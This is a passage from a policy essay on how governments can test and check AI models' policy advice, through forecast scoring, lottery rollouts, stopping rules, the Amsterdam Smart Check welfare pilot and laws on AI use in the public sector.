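Even a model that has never read about the outcome can get hints from the choice of questions. A tester who picks ten old welfare schemes because each led to a public inquiry will give full marks to a model that predicts failure every time. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) describes this problem and adds that questions written after the event often contain oddly specific details that give away the answer. It also shows that search engines can return later information even when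 the tester restricts the results to earlier dates.

The cleanest solution is to test a model that has never seen later text. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) presents a chatbot trained only on text available up to 1999, and *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) goes back much further. A tester could fairly ask the 1999 model what Moving to Opportunity would do for the children, since the last families had enrolled only the year before. But these models are much weaker than current ones, because they are small and far less digitised text exists from earlier periods. Their scores are therefore weak evidence of how well the models that governments use can forecast. They are more useful for measuring the bias itself, by comparing them with ordinary models of the same size.

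Other researchers try to stop current models from using information about what happened later. The system in *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* breaks a model's reasoning into claims, checks the date of each, and makes the model try again without the ones that came too late. *TEMPO* (2026) trains models to use only evidence from before a given date. On tasks such as predicting salaries and legal outcomes, this cut leakage from 2–13% to 0.6–3.7%. *TEMPO* also argues that any leakage invalidates a test, and by that standard the remaining amount is still too much. Such methods may also miss the effect of later information on which evidence a model chooses. A model trained on data showing that the vouchers helped young children could cite only studies from 1994 and still choose the ones that turned out to be right.

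The best test of a current model is to have it forecast results that nobody has published yet. Vivalt's test of forecasts for economic trials used the same principle, which can also work for long-term outcomes. Testers can collect models' forecasts before a study like Tennessee's releases its next round of results. Ministries could also create such tests. If a school system allocated places by lottery in 2010, officials could link the applicants to tax records today, but collect the models' forecasts before anyone looks at the data. Forecasting the results would be somewhat easier than making the original decision, because a model in 2026 has information on how similar programmes have fared since 2010. There are also few old lotteries that officials could use.

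### Advice as a series of dated predictions

As with growth forecasts, a ministry can check advice on preschools only if the advice contains dated, numerical predictions, such as a 70% chance that children who win a preschool place by lottery will score higher in third-grade mathematics than children who lose. The ministry should choose the questions itself, because an adviser could otherwise build an excellent record by predicting the obvious. It should also ask the adviser to predict what would happen under the main alternative, though that forecast can be scored only if some areas try it.

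Very long-range forecasts are rarely scored. In 2023, the psychologist Philip Tetlock and colleagues published a study of predictions, some looking 25 years ahead, that experts had made in 1988 and 1997 about the spread of nuclear weapons and changes to national borders. Specialists were more accurate than generalists about nuclear weapons but not about borders. Long-range skill therefore seems possible in some subjects, but a ministry can't assume that an adviser who is skilled in one will be skilled in another. Both subjects also change slowly and were chosen to give the forecasters a fair chance.

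A short record proves very little. If an adviser gives 20 predictions a 70% chance each and is perfectly calibrated, 14 should come true on average. The margin of error for the share that comes true, at two standard errors, is:

2 × √(0.7 × 0.3 / 20) ≈ 0.20

A success rate anywhere from 50% to 90% is therefore consistent with perfect calibration. An adviser whose "70%" predictions come true only 55% of the time could easily get 14 right by luck. Narrowing the margin to 5 points would take about 336 predictions.

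That calculation also assumes that the predictions succeed or fail independently, but predictions about a single reform don't. In a recession, school budgets, attendance and test scores may all fall short of what was predicted. With a correlation of 0.2 between the predictions, 20 of them provide about as much information as 4 independent ones, and the margin of error grows to 45 points. A ministry would learn more from one prediction about each of 20 unrelated policies than from 20 predictions about preschools.

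Most of a ministry's record will also consist of short-term predictions, because those can be scored soonest. Using them to judge an adviser's long-term forecasts treats short-term accuracy as a surrogate for long-term accuracy, and it may not be a good one. A model could predict test scores after one year very well and still predict poorly whether the gains will last.

### Judging the reasoning instead

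If the outcome is too far away, a ministry can still examine how the adviser reached its conclusion. The simplest way is to have experts grade the brief without knowing who wrote it. They can catch a misread study, a missing alternative or a cost estimate that leaves out teachers' pensions, but not a mistake they share, such as assuming a fiscal multiplier of 0.5 in early 2010. Many education experts would likewise have approved of Tennessee's programme in 2009.

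An official can test a model without expert knowledge by changing irrelevant details, as AlgorithmWatch did. The official can ask the same question in ten different wordings, reverse the order of the options, or say that the minister favours one option and then the other. But a model that has learned a false belief from thousands of articles will probably repeat it in all ten answers. Some changes in wording should also change the recommendation, such as replacing "districts" with "rural districts", so someone has to decide beforehand which differences ought to matter.

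A third check is to ask other forecasters to estimate the same quantities. If the model predicts that the reform will raise the share of children who finish school by 6 percentage points, while a panel of researchers and experienced forecasters predicts 1 point, the ministry has a reason to investigate long before the reform's effects appear. The model's forecast may rest on a good argument that the panel missed. Agreement is weaker evidence, because the panel may share the model's errors.

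These checks can lower a ministry's confidence in advice more easily than they can raise it. Contradictory answers or a misread study are good reasons to reject a brief, but a brief that passes every check may still be wrong about how the world works.

### Rollouts that measure

A staged rollout introduces a policy in a few places first. Choosing those places by lottery allows a fair comparison with the places still waiting. The comparison is usually unfair when officials choose, because they tend to start with the most eager or best-prepared districts, which might have improved anyway.

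How precisely a rollout measures the effect depends on what the lottery assigns. Imagine 60 districts, half of which start the preschool reform early, with 100 children tested in each. The children within a district resemble one another because they share teachers and local conditions. If the correlation between them is 0.05, the 3,000 children in each half are worth only as many independent children as this:

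3,000 / (1 + 99 × 0.05) ≈ 504

The margin of error is then about 0.13 SD, so the evaluation could miss an effect as large as most of those in Tennessee. If the lottery instead assigned places to individual children within each district, as in Tennessee, the margin would be about 0.05 SD for the same number of children.

A lottery among children, like a small trial of housing benefit, can't measure effects that appear only at full scale. Kindergarten teachers may change their lessons, for example, once most of their pupils already know the alphabet. Raji and Liu describe a design from economics that can detect such effects. Researchers first decide by lottery what share of children each district will offer places to, perhaps 20% in some districts and 80% in others, and then choose the children by a second lottery. If children without a place do better or worse in the 80% districts than in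 the 20% districts, the programme is affecting them too.

For many policies, the comparison ends when the last district joins. Once every city has a new rent ceiling, for example, no tenants remain under the old one. Preschool is an exception because children attend only at age four. Children who were four in a late district before the reform arrived will never get a place, so researchers can compare them with children from the early districts for the rest of their lives.

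Randomising the policy doesn't measure what the advice contributed, since officials may ignore or misuse even accurate predictions. To measure that, a government would have to randomise who receives the advice. Wang and Baiocchi propose a design in which some decision-makers always see a system's recommendations, some never do, and others start or stop seeing them at staggered dates. The system records its recommendations even when nobody sees them. If 60 district heads each chose their own preschool curriculum, an education ministry could use this design to compare children's results in districts with and without the advice. The difference would reflect how the heads responded to the advice, including any good advice they ignored.

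The design works for a system that makes one clear recommendation per decision and doesn't change during the trial. Wang and Baiocchi note that many language models don't meet these conditions. The design also needs many decision-makers, so it can't assess advice to one cabinet on one national law.

### One reform, followed for fifteen years

Suppose an education ministry's AI model recommends a free preschool year for poor four-year-olds, in classes of twelve with plenty of play. The minister accepts the idea but sets the class size at twenty. The first year has places for half of the 6,000 applicants, who are chosen by lottery.

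| When | What the ministry records | What this could reveal about the adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Day one | The prompt, the documents and the model version; the options it rejected; the staff's own forecasts; the minister's changes; the lottery results | Whether the advice survives rewording, and where it differs from what the staff would have said |
| Year 1, age 5 | Test scores, class sizes, teachers' qualifications, costs, and where the other children spent the year | Whether it can predict immediate effects and practical problems |
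| Year 5, age 9 | Test scores, special education and discipline | Whether it foresaw how long the gains would last |
| Year 15, age 19 | School completion and college entry | Whether the benefits that justified the reform appeared |

The most important entry on day one is a second set of forecasts, because the model's original ones were for classes of twelve, which no district will have. If the ministry doesn't ask the model for new forecasts after the minister's change, no one will be able to tell whether a later disappointment was due to the model's advice or to the change. Suppose the new forecasts are that children who win a place, compared with those who don't, will score 0.20 SD higher on tests after one year and 0.05 SD higher after five, and that one percentage point more of them will finish school.

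After one year the measured gain is 0.22 SD, with a margin of 0.05, so the forecast was good. Before the minister announces a success, as he or she will want to, the ministry should look at what the children outside the programme did. In the closely studied group in Tennessee, 63% of the children who missed out on preschool stayed at home with a parent, relative or other carer. In the Boston lottery, 72% of the control group went to another of the city's preschools. The same programme would therefore look much less effective in Boston than in Tennessee, and a model that had no information about the local alternatives could mispredict the measured effect even if it was right about the programme itself.

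After five years, the children with a place are 0.08 SD behind those without one. The margin of error is still 0.05, so the forecast of a small gain was almost certainly wrong. Records from day one and year one help explain why. If most districts hired unqualified teachers, poor execution may be to blame, although a good adviser might have warned about a shortage. If the districts did everything as planned, the model was wrong about how the programme would affect children later. The same scrutiny should apply to the ministry's own experts. If they had forecast a gain of 0.15 SD, the model was still the better adviser because its error was smaller.

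At year fifteen, 82% of the children with a place have finished school, compared with 80% of the others. The margin of error is about 2 points, so the result is consistent with no effect, the one-point gain the model forecast, or a four-point gain. Earnings would be more informative, but at 19 many of the children are still studying. The income gains from Moving to Opportunity appeared in the participants' mid-twenties, so the ministry needs to keep the lottery records for at least another five years.

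The exercise has produced a fairly good measurement of a preschool reform and a single case in the adviser's long-term record. To judge such models' long-term advice in general, governments would have to pool their records, as with budget forecasts. By then, the model that gave the advice will be obsolete, but the records will still be useful. Before the ministry publishes the fifteen-year results, it could give the day-one documents to the models of that time and ask what happened to the children. This would delay publication by only a few weeks, and the ministry could still choose not to use the models it tested.

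## What limits the damage when advice is wrong?

A ministry may wait fifteen years to learn whether the advice behind its preschool reform was good, so it needs safeguards that work in the meantime. Some can stop a bad recommendation from becoming policy, and others limit how many people a bad policy reaches or how long it lasts. Researchers have tested few of these safeguards on AI policy advice, so most of the evidence comes from past failures and from automated decisions on individual cases.

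### Checks before the decision

The simplest safeguard is to look up the sources. At ten minutes each, an official could have checked all 67 academic citations in South Africa's draft AI policy in about eleven hours and would have found the fictitious ones. This check doesn't catch a real study that the model summarized incorrectly or left out. Reading every source in full would take weeks, but the official could read the three or four studies the recommendation depends on and only confirm that the others exist.

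Officials can routinely check a model's advice by rewording the question. Germany's guidelines for federal officials, a guide from Cambridge's Bennett School and AlgorithmWatch all recommend trying several prompts. This takes minutes and can reveal a slant, but not a false claim that the model repeats every time. An official with a favourite policy could also choose the answer that supports it, so the submission should mention any disagreement among the answers. No experiment has yet shown that officials who vary their prompts give better advice.

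The third check is for an analyst to write down her own forecast before she sees the model's. Green cites experiments in which people made better decisions this way. It takes more effort than the other two checks because she has to do work the model was supposed to save her, but it also keeps her in practice. It won't catch a mistake that she and the model both make.

Fourie and colleagues address similar issues in five principles whose initials spell CRAFT. The last column of this table lists evidence an auditor could request if a ministry said it had followed the principles when setting its rent ceiling. That column is not part of their proposal.

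| Principle | What officials should do | What an auditor could ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Decide what the model is for, choose the model and data deliberately, and stay able to work without it | A recent forecast of arrears that staff made without a model |
| Rigour | Check the output against original sources and with human experts | The main studies, with the analyst's notes |
| Accountability | Make a specific person answerable for each decision | Her name and a list of what she checked |
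| Fairness | Work out whom the model under-represents and look for information about them elsewhere | Interviews with tenants who are missing from the rent statistics |
| Transparency | Disclose how they used the model, in more detail if it affected the substance | A statement that the model made the forecast and didn't just polish the wording |

Fourie and colleagues follow their own rule on disclosure, stating that they used a language model to help collect and synthesise sources, to critique parts of the text and to draft their summary table. They offer no evidence that ministries that adopt the principles make fewer mistakes.

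AlgorithmWatch complains that official guidance requires oversight without specifying what that involves. An official can technically comply with a rule that a human must be "in the loop" by skimming a summary and approving it. Britain's AI Playbook, the government's handbook for officials, tells them to "review and validate AI outputs", which assumes that a reviewer can tell what the AI contributed. Germany's guidelines require traceable results but let each authority decide which steps it can hand to AI without losing traceability. AlgorithmWatch found similar gaps in documents from the European Commission and the EU's Court of Justice.

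A reviewer who looks at one document at a time also can't see an error repeated across many documents. If forty officials receive the same skewed answer, each sees one plausible answer, and only someone who compares their chats could notice the pattern. AlgorithmWatch's remedies are still tentative. It wants officials to treat AI output as a first draft full of choices they didn't make, to show how they challenged or accepted those choices, and to record their experience and discuss it with colleagues. The second of these is the easiest to enforce, because a reviewer can check whether a submission includes the explanation. AlgorithmWatch recognises that officials could still fill it in mechanically.

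### Starting small, with a rule for stopping

A staged rollout limits the damage from errors that survive these checks. If a ministry first tries its new rent ceiling in a tenth of the country, a mistake affects only about that share of tenants. The ministry should decide beforehand what result will make it stop, such as arrears rising more than two percentage points faster than in comparable towns. After the launch, a minister who has praised the policy in parliament has a motive to explain away bad figures.

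A stopping rule can also end a good policy by accident. Suppose a harmless ceiling has a 5% chance of breaching the limit in any one quarter through random variation. If the quarters are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in two years is:

1 − 0.95⁸ ≈ 34%

To bring this back down to 5%, the ministry would have to set a limit that a harmless ceiling has only about a 0.6% chance of breaching each quarter. It would then be slower to notice real harm. One compromise is a low limit that triggers an investigation and a higher one that automatically restores the old ceiling.

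Some measures can't be reversed. A ministry can raise a rent ceiling again, but if it sells its public housing on a model's advice, it may never be able to buy the homes back. It should demand stronger evidence before selling, or sell a few homes first. But a staged rollout misses harm that appears only after the trial ends or only when the policy applies everywhere.

### Amsterdam's welfare model

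Amsterdam's Smart Check is a well documented example of a government stopping an algorithm after a pilot. It scored welfare applications and flagged those that seemed to need investigation. Smart Check assessed individual cases, but the city had to decide, as a ministry does with a new policy, whether to extend something that had looked good before it was tried.

Amsterdam took many precautions with its welfare model. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes a model trained on 3,400 past investigations. It used 15 characteristics, left out nationality, gender and age, and let staff see how it reached a score. The city hoped to investigate fewer people, find errors in a larger share of those cases and save €2.4 million a year. A council of benefit recipients and advocates opposed the project and asked the city in March 2022 to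 abandon it. The city had already dropped some variables in response to the council's criticism, but it continued the project.

Before the pilot, the city ran the model on about eleven months of earlier applications, and investigators rechecked the flagged ones without consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives these results for the first version:

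| Applicants | Flagged | Share of flags that were wrong | Share of all applicants wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch | 34.6% | 39.6% | 13.7% |
| Non-Dutch | 53.0% | 33.3% | 17.7% |

The last column is the product of the other two. The model treated non-Dutch applicants worse by that measure, but Dutch applicants worse by the middle one, because a flag on a Dutch applicant was more likely to be wrong. When two groups differ in how often their applications really need investigation, correcting one of these gaps tends to widen the other. A stopping rule that only requires a model to be "unbiased" therefore lets officials choose the measure after seeing the results. Amsterdam chose the last column in advance because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

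The city then changed the weight of different cases in the training data, and most of the gap between nationalities disappeared. In internal tests, the model was also 20% more accurate than caseworkers. In 2023 the city tried it on nearly 1,600 live applications. The model now flagged more people than caseworkers had and was hardly better at finding applications that needed investigation. The bias had also reversed. Dutch applicants were more likely than others to be wrongly flagged, and women were 22% more likely than men.

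The model probably flagged too many people because its threshold was too low. More than half of the cases in its training data had needed investigation, while caseworkers normally flagged about 7% of people. The city could have raised the threshold. Nobody has explained the reversed bias as convincingly, and some of it may have been chance. If the pilot included 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 15% of the men and 18.3% of the women, the difference would be 3.3 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 3.7. The real figures may differ, but a pilot of this size can't reliably detect moderate bias.

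The project's staff wanted about another year to improve the model. Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, ended the pilot in November 2023 and later said he would have found it very difficult to justify continuing with a biased algorithm. The project had cost roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for advice from Deloitte. That was worth paying if the alternative was using the model on every applicant for years. Smart Check had passed its tests on old data, which shows why a ministry should not rely on such tests alone.

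Amsterdam went back to its caseworkers, whom its own analysis had found to be biased against women and Dutch applicants. The city has repeatedly postponed a promised study of human bias in the process, according to the Pulitzer Center. The Pulitzer Center also describes a caseworker reviewing each application alongside the model during the pilot, but Lighthouse Reports says the model fully replaced the old screening, so the city could no longer compare the two. A pilot should keep such a comparison running, because a flawed model may still be better than the process it would replace. In Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination*, researcher Hilde Weerts argues that one can establish discrimination only after it has occurred. If she is right, a city has to keep checking for discrimination after any pilot, whichever process it chooses.

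### Correcting a policy already in force

Appeals help the person who appeals, but they protect other people only if someone looks for a pattern. In Robodebt, for example, the 2017 tribunal ruling against income averaging did not help other recipients. A government could require a review of the rule itself when too many appeals succeed. Suppose a benefits agency normally loses 10% of its appeals and reviews the rule if it loses at least 30 in a batch of 200. It would review a sound rule after less than 2% of batches. If a faulty rule raised the losses to 20%, the agency would review it after about 97% of batches.

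The trigger misses people who never appeal, and most recipients in Robodebt's pilot didn't even respond to the department. It also helps little when a rent ceiling is bad, because a tribunal can only check whether the ministry applied the ceiling correctly. The ministry would need other signals, such as eviction cases, applications to hardship funds and reports from debt advisers, and a rule for when these require it to review the forecast.

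The government can pause enforcement while it investigates. If an agency sends out 1,000 repayment demands a month, averaging £1,000 each, a three-month pause delays £3 million. At 4% annual interest, that costs at most £30,000, plus any debts that become impossible to collect. If 30% of the demands are wrong, the pause spares 900 people a false debt while it lasts, and permanently if the agency then corrects its method. A pause should leave people with their money. The Dutch tax authority instead suspended allowances when it suspected fraud, so families went without the money during the delay.

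Many proposals require a named official to answer for the advice. This could make her check more carefully, but the head of Social Services vouched for Robodebt's legality without checking. The requirement is more useful if the official must also state what she examined, and if responsibility passes to her successor when she changes jobs, since she may leave in the second year of a fifteen-year policy.

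Preserved prompts and outputs let an investigator find out where an error began, as the court did in the American humanities case. Storing them is cheap. At five kilobytes each, the 1.3 million messages sent through Britain's Redbox would fit on a memory stick, though the attached documents would need more space. A bigger problem is that officials who expect journalists to read their prompts may move to private chatbots, which leave no official record. A government could reduce this risk by keeping recent prompts confidential but available to auditors. Records can prevent harm only if somebody reads a sample of them before a scandal.

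### What the law covers

Most legal duties apply to decisions about individuals, not to advice about policy. The EU's AI Act imposes strict duties on a list of high-risk uses, including systems that help public authorities grant, reduce or reclaim essential benefits. The list covers a system that decides housing benefit claims, but not one that advises a minister on the rent ceiling for all claims. The Act also requires disclosure when AI-generated text is published to inform the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. This duty doesn't cover confidential submissions, because they aren't published.

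In November 2025, the European Commission proposed amendments, known as the Digital Omnibus, that would postpone the duties for listed uses from August 2026 to December 2027 at the latest. The delay would affect benefit systems but not ministerial advice, which was never on the list. Another proposed change would affect advice. Article 4 of the Act requires organisations that use AI for any purpose to ensure that their staff understand it well enough. AlgorithmWatch warns that the Omnibus may take this responsibility off organisations and leave governments and the Commission with a general task of promoting AI literacy.

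American federal agencies follow a White House memorandum of April 2025 on "high-impact" AI. It covers systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on rights or safety, and requires testing before use, monitoring, human oversight and a way to appeal. Some policy advice might count as high-impact. But an agency can argue that these duties don't apply because a model's summary was only one of many inputs to a new regulation.

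Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making covers even systems that only assist an official. Federal departments must assess a system's impact, publish the assessment and offer people recourse. However, the directive applies only to decisions about a person or business that deals with the government. Deloitte's report on nurses and doctors for Newfoundland and Labrador would fall outside it because the report gave general advice and was written for a province rather than a federal department.

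Britain relies mainly on disclosure. Its Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard has required departments since February 2024 to publish a tool's technical details, risks and human oversight, according to a ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Public Sector* (2025). The requirement covers only tools that significantly influence decisions or interact with the public, according to a later answer in Parallel Parliament's *Government Departments* (2026). Advisory tools can meet that test, and Redbox had a record. But the record describes the tool, so it doesn't show which ministerial submissions drew on Redbox or what officials asked it.

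Nobody else in government seems to collect that information. In November 2023 the technology department said it did not identify or track new uses of AI in the public sector (UK Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2023). Three years later, a minister confirmed that the government still did not centrally track which models departments use. The defence ministry doesn't centrally track AI use in its policy documents either, and leaves individual staff to verify what a model produces (Thomas, *UK MoD does not centrally track AI use in policy documents*, 2026). If a supplier announced that one of its models had given faulty answers about housing costs for six months, the British government would have no central list of the advice to recheck.

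Public registers can omit systems they are supposed to cover. News From The States reports that New York State's AI inventory leaves out chatbots in at least seven county social services departments and an agency whose subcontractor uses AI to monitor and train caseworkers. Entries can also become outdated. *Researchworthiness*, Amsterdam's official Algorithm Register entry for Smart Check, correctly lists the model as out of use. Yet two years after the pilot, it still described the model as better than staff at choosing which applications to investigate and did not mention the pilot's results.

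A few rules do specifically mention advice or official answers. According to APS AI Tracker's *Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet*, that Australian department has committed not to let AI make the final decision on government advice. A model could still write the whole recommendation as long as a person approved it. Irish departments have a stricter rule on a narrower subject. *Government departments deny using AI to answer questions from TDs* (Hosford, 2026) reports that they told the Irish Examiner staff may use certain AI tools, but not to generate answers to members of parliament or the media. This ban is clear, but it protects the government's answers to parliament, and a minister's own briefing may need that protection more.

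### When delay does more harm

Opponents of these safeguards object that delay harms people too. If the higher rent ceiling would prevent evictions, more tenants lose their homes each month the ministry spends testing it. AlgorithmWatch replies that friction is an integral part of democracy. This is a good argument for keeping decisions open to scrutiny, but it doesn't address the harm to tenants evicted during a pilot.

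Whether the objection holds depends on how confident the minister is and how long a mistake would last. Suppose a one-year pilot in a tenth of the country would reliably show whether a policy works. If the policy is good, launching it everywhere at once brings the benefit to the other nine tenths a year earlier, which equals 10.8 months of benefit for the whole country. If it is bad and a national mistake takes four years to stop, launching at once causes 48 national months of harm instead of 1.2. With p as the probability that the policy is good, B as its monthly benefit if it is good and H as its monthly harm if it is bad, the minister should skip the pilot if:

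p × 10.8 × B > (1 − p) × 46.8 × H

| Situation | Confidence needed to skip the pilot |
|---|---|
| Benefit and harm are equally large, and a national mistake lasts four years | 81% |
| The same, but the government would stop a national mistake within one year | 50% |
| A mistake lasts four years, but the monthly benefit is five times the monthly harm | 46% |
| Benefit and harm are equally large, but the harm lasts twenty years wherever the policy has begun | 95% |

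The objection is therefore strong in an emergency, or when errors show quickly and the government can easily reverse them. It is weak when harm is permanent or hard to see, and it was weak for Robodebt, where a pause would mainly have postponed revenue. The minister can't simply base her confidence in a policy on the model that recommended it, unless that model has a good record on similar questions. And if a pilot couldn't give a reliable answer within a year, as with preschool, she would lose more by waiting for its results and learn less from them.

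Some safeguards cause hardly any delay. Looking up citations and varying prompts takes a day or two, and saving the prompts takes no time. Even when a pilot is worthwhile, the ministry can still help everyone else while they wait. It could pay temporary hardship grants across the country while it tests the new ceiling in a few towns, and stop the grants once it knows the result.
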